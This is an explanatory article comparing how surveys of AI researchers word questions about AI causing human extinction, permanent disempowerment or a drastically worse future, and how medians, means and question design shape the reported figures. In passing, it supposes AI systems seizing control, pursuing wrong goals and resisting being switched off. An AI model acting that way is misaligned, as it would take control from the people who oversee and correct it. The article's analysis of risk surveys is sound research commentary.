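# Question wording in surveys of AI researchers: extinction, disempowerment or a drastically worse future

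## What the questions ask and how to compare the answers

Since 2016 several groups have asked AI researchers how likely advanced AI is to end in disaster for humanity. Public discussion tends to lump the answers together as the chance of "doom". The published medians run from 2%, among machine learning authors who answered in 2019, to 30%, among people working on long-term AI risk who answered in 2021. Some of that spread comes from who answered, but the groups also described the disaster differently, as human extinction, as extinction or a permanent loss of power, or as a future worth drastically less than it could have been. A researcher could consistently give each description a different probability, so a gap between two surveys does not by itself show that their respondents disagree.

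The longest-running of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 by writing to authors at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 waves and summarises several surveys by others, including a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, a poll of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues, and a 2022 forecasting tournament run by Karger and colleagues. Two smaller surveys went to people who already worked on AI safety. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with long-term AI risk, ran one in 2021. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett ran the other, which the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) compares with earlier surveys. More recently,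 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked Nordic researchers its own question, as the Swedish news site Omni reported in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

| Year | Who answered | Respondents | Outcome in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts survey: authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues: authors at the same two conferences | 524 | the same |
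| 2021 | Bensinger: people working on long-term AI risk | 44 | overall value of the future "drastically less than it could have been" |
| 2021 (published) | Carlier, Clarke and Schuett: AI safety and governance researchers | 75 | existential catastrophe |
| 2022 | Michael and colleagues: computational linguists | 327 | a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" |
| 2022 | Karger and colleagues: forecasters and risk experts | 162 | human extinction |
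| 2022, 2023, 2024 | AI Impacts survey: authors at two venues, then six | 738; 2,778; 1,580 | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"; also extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" |
| 2026 | Svenska Dagbladet: Nordic researchers and experts | 50 | extinction or a comparable, permanent loss of human control over the future |

The counts are for whole surveys. Not every respondent saw every question.

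### The parts of a question

When people repeat a figure from these surveys, they most easily leave out the outcome it refers to. In the five-outcome question, which AI Impacts has used since 2016, respondents divide 100% among five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction is only an example, so each respondent has to decide what else counts as extremely bad. In 2022 AI Impacts added the extinction-or-disempowerment questions, whose outcome is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The Hungarian news site Portfolio, reporting on the 2024 wave in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), warned readers that the answers to these questions are not estimates of extinction alone.

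The term "existential catastrophe" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under his 2013 definition, one occurs if Earth-originating intelligent life dies out prematurely, or if something permanently and drastically destroys its potential "for desirable future development". Humanity could survive for a million years and still suffer an existential catastrophe of the second kind. The definition covers intelligent life, not human beings specifically, so the death of every human would not necessarily count if worthy successors carried on.

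The five-outcome question also asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. AI Impacts defines HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anybody adopts it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many of them come from an "existential-risk perspective", in particular those that have respondents take HLMI for granted. His objection is a good reason not to report answers to those questions as forecasts. It is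 weaker as a criticism of the five-outcome question itself, since somebody who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can still say what would follow if it did. The extinction-or-disempowerment questions don't ask respondents to assume HLMI.

The questions also differ in their causal clause, which states what must bring the outcome about. One version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question is about "future AI advances", which includes misuse, war and accidents as well as AI systems seizing control. Another is about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which excludes harm caused by a tyrant whose AI systems obey him perfectly. In one of Bensinger's questions, the future had to turn out worse because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. In the other, the cause had to be that AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

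The questions also differ in their time limits. In the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the last of the three AI Impacts versions is the "future AI advances" question with "within the next 100 years" added. Karger and colleagues set the end date at 2100 and Svenska Dagbladet at 2050, while most of the other questions about extinction or lost value have no end date.

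The form of the answer also differs. Respondents to the extinction-or-disempowerment questions can type any number. In the five-outcome question the numbers must add up to 100, so a higher number for "on balance bad" leaves less for "extremely bad". Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered a list of percentages to choose from, and the linguists surveyed by Michael and colleagues could only agree or disagree.

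### The containment rule

One piece of probability theory does most of the work in comparing such questions. If every case of A is also a case of B, then A cannot be more probable than B:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A), and so P(A) ≤ P(B).

AI Impacts uses this rule in its *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's methods, reasoning that a 5% risk within 100 years implies a risk of at least 5% over all time.

Suppose a respondent assigns a 4% probability to AI killing everyone, 6% to AI leaving people alive but permanently powerless, and 15% to AI wasting most of the future's value in some other way. She would answer 4% to a question about extinction, 10% to one about extinction or disempowerment, and 25% to one about a drastically less valuable future. Her beliefs are the same throughout, but her answers rise because each question includes the outcomes in the previous one and adds another.

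The step from 4% to 10% requires no assumption beyond the meaning of "or". The step from 10% to 25% also requires the assumption that a world without people, or one where people have lost all power, would be worth far less than the world could have been. Most respondents would probably accept this, but they don't have to. In the LessWrong discussion of *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a commenter pointed out that some seemingly contradictory answers become consistent "if we assume that some people believe that severe disempowerment is good". A researcher who would welcome handing the future over to wiser machines could consistently give extinction or disempowerment 30% and a drastically less valuable future 5%. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" makes such answers a little less likely, because a respondent who considers a handover benign may not count it as being as severe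 as extinction.

Conditions break the chain in another way. Write H for the event that HLMI is one day built. Then

P(bad outcome) = P(H) × P(bad outcome, given H) + P(not H) × P(bad outcome, given not H).

Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 12% chance that it would turn out extremely badly if it did. His answer to the five-outcome question, which assumes that HLMI will exist, is 12%. Without that assumption, his answer would be 6%, plus whatever risk he sees from weaker machines. Somebody who compared the 12% with his answer to an extinction-or-disempowerment question could easily mistake the effect of the assumption for an effect of the words "extremely bad". This matters less the more confident respondents are that HLMI will exist, and the two figures are almost the same for someone who thinks it practically certain.

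A causal clause can make answers just as hard to compare. A researcher whose main worry is dictators with obedient AI might put 10% on AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, and 3% on a drastically worse future that comes about because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. The 3% question has a broader outcome but a narrower cause, so neither event contains the other, and the containment rule doesn't determine which number should be higher. The rule does apply when two questions share the same outcome and one only narrows the cause. Extinction through human inability to control AI is one way for AI advances to cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall.

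This rule limits what one person can consistently believe. If the same people answer both questions and each of them follows the rule, the group's median, mean and share answering 10% or more follow it too. The results need not follow the rule when different people answer each question.

### Median, mean and share at 10% or more

Surveys boil hundreds of answers down to one or two figures, and the choice of figure can matter as much as the wording. Here are ten invented answers, in per cent and in order of size:

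0, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 25, 90

The median is the middle of the list, which for ten answers is halfway between the fifth and sixth, or 5%. The mean is the total divided by ten, 150 / 10, or 15%. Four of the ten respondents gave the outcome a probability of at least 10%, so the share at 10% or more is 40%. A headline could accurately report any of these three figures.

The mean, the median and the share of answers at 10% or more also respond to different changes. Lowering the highest answer from 90 to 40 cuts the mean to 10% but leaves the other two figures unchanged. Changing both 10s to 9s, a small change in opinion, cuts the share at 10% or more from 40% to 20%. Raising both 5s to 10s doubles the median. Jumps like these happen in real surveys because respondents favour round numbers. On the general "future AI advances" question, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the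 mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

For the same reason, "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" can give very different shares, 40% and 20% in the invented set. Grace and colleagues use "at least" in their abstract and "greater than" in one passage of their results, for the same figures. "At least" must be correct. The share was 51% for the wording about human inability to control AI, and if 51% of people had answered above 10%, the median would also have been above 10%. None of the medians for the survey's questions in this group was higher than 10%.

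Writers also sometimes confuse a probability with a share of respondents. Astral Codex Ten wrote of the 2016 survey that 5% of 1,634 experts "predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". The median respondent actually gave such an outcome a 5% chance, and the survey team invited 1,634 people, of whom 352 replied.

### Random assignment and separate surveys

The cleanest way to test whether wording changes people's answers is to assign the wordings at random, as AI Impacts does. Everyone in the 2023 wave who reached this part of the survey saw the five-outcome question and then, at random, one of three extinction-or-disempowerment questions. The general version got 1,321 answers, the version about inability to control got 661, and the version with the 100-year limit got 655. AI Impacts explains that each of these groups is an unbiased sample of all the respondents. The groups also answered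 in the same month and typed their numbers into the same kind of box, so any differences between their answers come from wording or chance.

Chance alone can produce noticeable differences between groups. With about 660 people per group and a share near 50%, the difference between two groups has a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points. In 2022, only 149 and 162 people answered the two versions then in use, so the standard error was nearly 6 points and a 10-point gap could have been pure chance. In 2023, 51% of one group gave at least a 10% chance to catastrophe through inability to control AI, while 47% of another gave at least 10% to catastrophe from AI advances in general. Under the containment rule, one person could not consistently give the first a higher probability than the second, but no individual contradicted themselves because nobody answered both questions.

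Random assignment also cannot show which words changed the answers. The same survey has an example on a different subject. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines will be able to do so for every occupation. These sound like nearly the same event, yet the forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. But respondents asked about tasks also read an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and those asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

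Answers from separate surveys are much harder to compare, because the surveys differ in several ways at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, which used a question adapted from the general extinction-or-disempowerment question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, against 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The paper lists possible reasons for the gap: the audience chose to come, it was a different population, the organisers had added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", people picked a band instead of typing a number, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. The two medians alone don't show how much of the gap, if any, is due to "unimpeded". Most comparisons between the surveys in the table above have the same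 weakness, though usually to a lesser degree.

### Five test futures

The wordings are easier to compare using concrete futures than abstract definitions. For each of the five futures below, the test is whether a respondent who expected it would have to count it under a given wording.

- Future A: AI development leads to the death of every human being.
- Future B: people survive but permanently lose power over their own future, which AI systems now decide.
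- Future C: people survive, perhaps in comfort, while competition among AI systems fills most of the future with things of little worth.
- Future D: a dictatorship makes itself permanent with the help of AI that does exactly what its rulers intend.
- Future E: things go well, better than today, but fall well short of the best that people could have attained.

Future A is easy to classify under every wording except Bostrom's, where the answer depends on what, if anything, comes after us. Future B distinguishes questions about extinction alone from questions about extinction or disempowerment. Future C is the clearest example of a value-eroded future, in which people or their successors live on but most of what could have made the future worthwhile is lost. Nobody has to die in it, and whether anybody has been "disempowered" is debatable. Future D tests the causal clause, because the outcome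 is dreadful but no AI system has disobeyed anyone. The word "drastically" makes Future E hard to classify, because the better a respondent thinks the best attainable future would be, the more likely they are to count a merely good one as a disaster.

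## "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)": the question asked since 2016

In the oldest AI Impacts question about how advanced AI might turn out, respondents must "assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist" and consider how "positive or negative" they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They answer by dividing 100% among five kinds of impact. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the scale runs from "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between the two ends come "on balance good", "on balance bad" and, in the middle, "more or less neutral".

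The respondent has to interpret each phrase. The question is conditional on HLMI being built, so if she thinks a weaker AI system might wipe out humanity first, she should leave that probability out of her answer. "Overall impact" requires her to weigh gains against harms, but the question gives no baseline. Somebody who expects nuclear war in a world without HLMI could call a fairly grim AI future "on balance good", while somebody who compares it with the present would call it bad. The question also sets no end date for "in the long run". If AI brought about a war that killed a billion people, and the survivors rebuilt within two centuries, a respondent thinking on a scale of a hundred thousand years might reasonably rate that war "more or less neutral".

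The hardest decision for respondents is where "on balance bad" ends and "extremely bad" begins. The only guide is the example in brackets, human extinction, which is close to the worst possible outcome for humanity. It doesn't show how much less severe an outcome could be and still count as "extremely bad".

### The five test futures

Future A, in which everyone dies, goes under "extremely bad" because human extinction is the example given. A respondent who would welcome machine successors could hardly disagree, since the question is about the impact on humanity. Future E, in which things go better than today but fall short of the best, belongs under one of the two good outcomes, because the phrase "positive or negative" gives no reason to compare it with the best future people could have had. Where the other three futures belong depends on the respondent's judgement.

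In Future B, people survive but AI systems permanently decide what happens to them. Most respondents would presumably rate this "extremely bad". However, a respondent who expects the AI systems to govern kindly could rate it "on balance good", and one who imagines a safe but dull captivity might choose "on balance bad".

In Future D, a dictatorship uses obedient AI to make itself permanent. The question covers every effect of HLMI, whoever gives the orders, so the respondent has to judge only how bad this future is. In 2023, 73% of the 1,345 people who rated a list of worrying scenarios thought that authoritarian rulers' use of AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues note in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that such ratings could reflect how disastrous a scenario would be, how likely it is, or both. A researcher who thinks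 a permanent dictatorship is likely and dreadful, but not as bad as extinction, could give a high probability to "on balance bad" and a tiny one to "extremely bad".

Respondents could place Future C, the value-eroded future, under almost any of the five outcomes. In it, people survive in comfort while most of the future fills up with things of little worth. A respondent who looks at how those people live might even choose the best outcome, whose example is "rapid growth in human flourishing", while one who looks at everything the future could have contained would call it extremely bad. Answers to the five-outcome question therefore don't give an estimate of the risk of a value-eroded future.

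Where respondents draw the line for "extremely bad" can change the numbers a lot. Suppose a respondent assumes HLMI and gives 3% to Future A, 4% to B, 6% to C, 5% to D, and the remaining 82% to futures that go well. Her answer for "extremely bad" is 3% if she reserves the category for extinction, 12% if she adds the loss of power and the dictatorship, and 18% if she also adds the wasted future. If she regards all four futures as bad to some degree, the two bad outcomes add up to 18% in every case, so their sum depends less on where people draw the line than "extremely bad" does alone. In 2023 the mean answers were 18% for "on balance bad" and 9% for "extremely bad", or 27% together. But the 27% also includes futures that are only mildly disappointing, so it is a poor measure of catastrophe.

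### Who answered

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and four co-authors, describes the 2016 survey, which 22% of the invited researchers answered. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 17% of them, or 738 people, took part. Of these, 559 answered the five-outcome question and 73% finished the questionnaire.

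The 2023 wave was much larger. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the team collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI or in the journal JMLR, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. They shuffled the list and ran a pilot, offering payment to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. After comparing the response rates, they offered $50 to everyone. About 8% of the emails bounced or failed. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. This time 95% finished, and 2,704 answered the five-outcome question.

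For the 2024 wave, according to Portfolio (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to authors at the same six venues and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. The team then removed people invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Portfolio reports this wave's answers to the extinction-or-disempowerment questions but not to the five-outcome question. The survey team thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds names.

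The response rate has fallen in every wave, from 22% to 17%, 15% and 10%. When Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that many AI researchers aren't much concerned about AI risk, and that such people may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%. If only 20% of nonrespondents would have done so, the share among everyone invited would be about 23%.

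AI Impacts had foreseen the problem. The team paid participants and gave few hints about the survey's content before researchers agreed to take part, and its checks for response bias found nothing that would change the results much. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, and Grace and colleagues take this as evidence that the sample isn't full of people who treat the subject as a cause. That is a fair reply to the suspicion that activists were especially likely to answer. It is a weaker reply to the objection that sceptics are missing, because a sample can contain very few enthusiasts and still have lost many people who find the whole subject silly.

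*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility that surveys like these instead overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Researchers can be optimistic about what AI will be able to do without expecting it to turn out well, so it is hard to say which way this would shift answers to the five-outcome question.

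Seniority offers a partial test, because researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. Of those who did take part, 59% gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%, compared with 58% of all participants. AI Impacts concludes that seniority made little difference. However, its figures by years in the field suggest that more experienced researchers may be slightly less worried. The share giving at least 5% was 54% among people with at least five years in their current field, 51% among those with at least ten, and 48% among those with at least twenty. The last group is probably small, because the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so the trend may not be real.

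### A constant median and a falling mean

| Outcome | 2016 median | 2019 median (Zhang and colleagues) | 2022 median | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% | 9% |

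The medians add up to 80% for 2016 and 60% for 2022, rather than 100%, because each is the middle of a separate list of answers, and a different person may be in the middle each time. The 2023 means do add up to 100%. A column of medians does not represent a typical researcher's opinion, because nobody who followed the instructions could have given those five numbers together.

The median probability given to "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

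In 2023, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, another 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more. The median fell in the middle group, and many people on either side could have changed their minds without moving it.

In 2022 the median was much closer to changing, since 48% of respondents already gave 10% or more. If about a dozen more of the 559 respondents had given 10%, the median would have been 10%. Newspapers could then have accurately reported that AI researchers' estimate of disaster had halved in little more than a year, even though the answers would have been almost the same as those that produced "unchanged at 5%".

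A few high answers account for much of the 2023 mean. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024 preprint) reports that one respondent in ten gave "extremely bad" at least 25% in 2023. Those respondents alone account for at least 2.5 points of the 9-point mean. Most of the five-point fall since 2022 therefore probably came from changes among the high answers. If ten respondents in a hundred had moved from 10% to 5%, the mean would have dropped by only half a point.

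Chance can't explain the fall in the share of respondents who gave a probability of 10% or more. The share fell by 10 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two years is about 2.3 points. The question's wording didn't change, so it can't explain the fall either. Adding four venues doesn't seem to have caused it, because the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, held very similar opinions to the full sample.

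AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions between the two waves, and answers to a question can depend on which questions come before it. Dropouts in 2022 may also have contributed to the fall. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If such people were less likely to drop out in 2022, the answers that year would have been higher than those of the full group. In 2023, almost everyone who started the survey answered the question. This is only a guess, but it would produce a fall of the kind that AI Impacts observed.

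Respondents may also have changed what they counted as "extremely bad". The average probability of "extremely good" outcomes also fell between 2022 and 2023, so people shifted some weight from both ends of the scale towards the middle, and the median for "on balance bad" rose from 10% to 15%. Some researchers may have become less afraid, while others may have had the same fears but counted fewer of them as "extremely bad", perhaps after a year in which open letters had made AI disaster a public subject. The question doesn't define the boundary between its two bad outcomes, so it is impossible to tell from the answers how much each explanation accounts for the change.

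Whatever its cause, the fall shows that the share of respondents giving a probability of 10% or more can change by ten points in fourteen months, even with the same wording and a similar pool of respondents. A ten-point gap between two separate surveys with different wordings is therefore weak evidence of a wording effect.

In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad". Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still put "extremely bad" at 5% or more. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave "extremely good" at least 5%. AI Impacts sums this up by saying that there are few confident optimists or pessimists. The format may contribute a little to the pattern, because somebody who sees five boxes may feel that each should get some probability and type a small number into a box he would have ignored in an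 open conversation.

### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues ran their 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, between the first two AI Impacts waves. They invited 2,652 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in 2018, and 524 (20%) took part. Respondents divided their probabilities among five outcomes with the same labels as in the AI Impacts surveys, including the examples of human extinction and human flourishing. Their median for "extremely bad" was 2%, less than half the figure in any AI Impacts wave.

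Because the labels were identical, the description of the outcome can't explain the difference. The two projects did differ in the year, the individual researchers who replied, and the rest of the questionnaire. The 2019 answers resemble those of 2016 on most other outcomes, as the table shows. The median for "extremely good" was 20% in both years and 10% in 2022, so machine learning authors seem to have been more hopeful before 2022. ChatGPT can't have caused that change, because AI Impacts closed the 2022 wave in August, before ChatGPT launched. Greater hopefulness doesn't explain the low 2019 median for "extremely bad", because the respondents of 2016 were equally hopeful and gave 5%.

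The gap between medians of 2% and 5% could also come from a difference of only eight percentage points in the share of respondents who gave 5% or more. In 2023, that share was 58%. A median of 2% means that at least half of the respondents gave 2% or less, so at most 50% can have given 5% or more. The real difference may have been larger, but the medians alone don't show whether it was.

If the median moved between 2% and 5% while the labels stayed the same, then a change in the year, the respondents or the surrounding questions can produce a gap that large by itself. The wording still matters, because a question can get stable answers from group after group and still leave each respondent to decide what it refers to.

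Grace, who has led all four AI Impacts waves, later wrote that the levels of badness in the question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", so the 2022 wave added the extinction-or-disempowerment questions. She kept the old question so that the series could continue and the team could compare the answers to both.

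## "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment": three versions of one question

Every version of the question that AI Impacts added in 2022 begins "What probability do you put on" and names the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differ in the cause they specify and in whether they set a deadline.

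| Version | Cause named in the question | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | none |
| Loss-of-control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none |
| 100-year (added in 2023) | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" |

Each respondent got one version at random. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* prints the differing phrases in bold, but respondents saw no bold type, so a researcher asked about "human inability to control" could not tell from the question that a colleague was answering a broader one.

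In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace explains that the team deliberately chose an outcome wider than extinction to include scenarios that are "effectively the end of humanity" even if some people are still alive. She acknowledges the drawback that nobody can tell how much of an answer refers to literal extinction.

### Which futures count

Under the wording "similarly permanent and severe", disempowerment counts only if it is about as permanent and as severe as extinction. A century of rule by machines that people later overthrew would not be permanent enough to qualify, however miserable it was. Severity is harder to judge, because respondents have to decide how bad life without power must be before it is comparable to extinction.

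| Future | General | Loss-of-control | 100-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everybody dies | counts | counts if people could not control the AI | counts if it happens in time |
| B: AI systems permanently decide what happens to people | counts, unless their rule seems benign | usually counts | counts if it happens in time |
| C: people live on, most of the future's value is lost | depends on who was in charge | depends on who was in charge | as for the general version, if in time |
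| D: permanent dictatorship with obedient AI | debatable | does not count | debatable |
| E: a good future, short of the best | does not count | does not count | does not count |

Whether a version of the question includes Future A can depend on the cause. If a terrorist used an obedient AI system to design a plague that killed everyone, the general version would include it and the loss-of-control version would not. Future B can raise the same difficulty. People might gradually hand their decisions to AI systems because the systems decide better, and never try to take them back. They would end up without power, but "inability to control" would be an odd description because they chose to give it up.

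Disempowerment concerns who is in charge, regardless of how valuable the future is, so Future C is hard to classify. If the people in it could not have stopped the competition among AI systems, they have permanently lost their say over nearly everything outside their own homes. Whether that is as severe as extinction depends, as with "extremely bad", on whether the respondent considers the comfortable survivors or everything the future could have held. People could also keep all their power and lose just as much of the future's value through their own bad choices, which no version of the question would count. These questions therefore cover some value-eroded futures and miss others, depending on the respondent's own ideas about power and severity.

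Whether Future D, the dictatorship, counts depends on how a respondent reads "of the human species". One respondent could say that the species still controls its own affairs because the dictator is human. Another could say that a species has lost its power when all but a few of its members have. Both readings fit the wording. The loss-of-control version excludes the dictatorship because the dictator controls his AI, unless the respondent takes "human inability to control" to include everyone else's failure to restrain him.

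The 100-year deadline works well for extinction, which would have a definite date, but less well for a loss of power that starts in 2100 and becomes irreversible in 2180. In that case, the respondent has to decide whether the cause or the whole outcome must fall within the century.

### The answers in 2022 and 2023

| Year | Version | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
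| 2022 | General | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| 2022 | Loss-of-control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| 2023 | General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 2023 | Loss-of-control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 2023 | 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In every row the mean is two to three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. The middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points for the general version, which would fit a range from 1% to 20%, and 29 points for the loss-of-control version, which would fit 1% to 30%. So the two groups seem to have had similar shares of sceptics, with more people giving high numbers in the loss-of-control group.

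Answers to the 100-year version were lower than answers to the general version, as the containment rule requires, but only by 1.8 points in the mean and 6 points in the share of respondents answering 10% or more. Taken at face value, the two means imply that researchers put nearly nine-tenths of the risk before the 2120s. That is plausible, since the same survey's forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047, and people who expect HLMI that soon would expect its dangers soon too. But the gap would also be small if many respondents overlooked the 100-year limit.

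The answers hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. The mean rose by half a point on the general version and fell by about a point on the loss-of-control version, while the medians did not change. Over the same fourteen months, the mean for "extremely bad" in the five-outcome question fell from 14% to 9%. The 2022 groups were small, but a five-point fall on the extinction-or-disempowerment questions would probably still have shown. Its absence is evidence against the explanation that the five-outcome mean fell because less worried people had dropped out of the 2022 survey and left its averages too high. AI Impacts puts the extinction-or-disempowerment questions at the end, so dropouts should have inflated their 2022 averages at least as much. The results fit better with the idea that respondents had the same fears in both years but called fewer of them "extremely bad" in 2023.

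### Why the narrower question got the higher answers

The loss-of-control version covers only some of the outcomes in the general version, so its answers should have been no higher. In both years they were higher, with a median of 10% against 5%. Grace and colleagues call the answers to the three versions "mostly consistent" and do not explain the reversal.

Respondents favour round numbers, so a few people can move a median from 5% to 10%, and this explains much of the difference between the medians. In 2023, 340 of the 661 people who saw the loss-of-control version (51.4%) gave at least 10%. The median is the 331st answer, so if ten of those 340 had answered 5% instead of 10%, it would have dropped below 10%, and a few more such changes would have brought it down to 5%. On the general version, about 620 of the 1,321 respondents gave at least 10%. If forty more had answered 10% instead of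 5%, the median would have been 10%, but the mean would have risen by only 0.15 percentage points.

The difference between 10% and 5% is therefore a modest difference in opinion, although it sounds like a doubling of the risk. Comparisons between groups of respondents need the same caution. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% on these questions, and those who had studied in Europe or North America gave 5%, which could reflect a large difference in opinion or a difference of a few dozen answers.

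Round numbers can't explain the difference in means, though. The loss-of-control mean was 4.8 points above the general mean in 2022 (standard error about 2.7) and 3.2 points above it in 2023 (standard error about 1.2). The 2022 gap could easily be chance. The 2023 gap is more than two and a half standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred tries, and it is in the same direction as the 2022 gap. Something in the wording probably raised the answers.

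One candidate is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory of probability judgement around this kind of effect in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account people judge descriptions of events, and each description gets a degree of "support", roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The probability a person gives to A, when the only alternative is B, is

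P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support. Suppose a researcher reads "future AI advances causing human extinction" and thinks of evidence for it with a strength of 1, against evidence for a tolerable future with a strength of 19. She answers 1/20, or 5%. A colleague with the same knowledge reads about people being unable to control AI, remembers an argument he once heard about machines that resist being switched off, and ends up with a strength of 2. He answers 2/21, or about 9.5%.

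Tversky and Koehler's central claim is that a broad description gets no more support than the total its parts get when they are listed separately. Their theory allows a single part to get more support than the whole, but doesn't generally predict it. Earlier work by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on what they called the conjunction fallacy provides better evidence that this can happen. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its event was the first event plus an invasion. As with the AI Impacts questions, no forecaster saw both descriptions.

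This may not explain the whole gap among AI researchers. About half of the 2023 respondents had already rated eleven worrying scenarios before reaching the extinction-or-disempowerment question, and in two of those scenarios a powerful AI system has the wrong goals. These respondents hardly needed the phrase "human inability to control" to remind them of the idea. If the phrase works by helping people imagine the outcome, the gap between the versions should therefore be smaller among them than among the other respondents. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so readers can check this.

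Another possibility is that some respondents took the loss of control for granted. The question is about the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" a catastrophe. Compare it with "What is the probability of the driver's drunkenness causing an accident?" Most people would assume that the driver is drunk and estimate how likely he is to crash. A respondent who reads the AI question that way answers with the probability of catastrophe given that people cannot control AI, whereas a literal reader should multiply:

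P(loss of control causes catastrophe) = P(loss of control) × P(it causes catastrophe, given loss of control).

A respondent who thinks loss of control is 25% likely, and catastrophe 40% likely if it happens, should answer 10% to the version about loss of control. If she also sees a 3% risk of catastrophe from terrorism, war or accidents involving AI that follows instructions, she should answer 13% to the general version. If she reads the loss-of-control version as assuming that control has been lost, she will answer 40%. That doesn't contradict her other answers, because it is her estimate of how likely catastrophe is once control is lost.

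A minority of such readers could produce the 2023 result. Suppose literal readers of the loss-of-control version would have averaged 13%, a little below the mean for the general version, and people who assumed the loss of control would have averaged 40%. If a quarter of the group made that assumption, the overall mean would be about 20%, close to the actual 19.4%. These inputs are invented, and other combinations would work as well, but they also fit the spread of the answers, since a minority giving much higher numbers would raise the upper end and leave the lower end unchanged.

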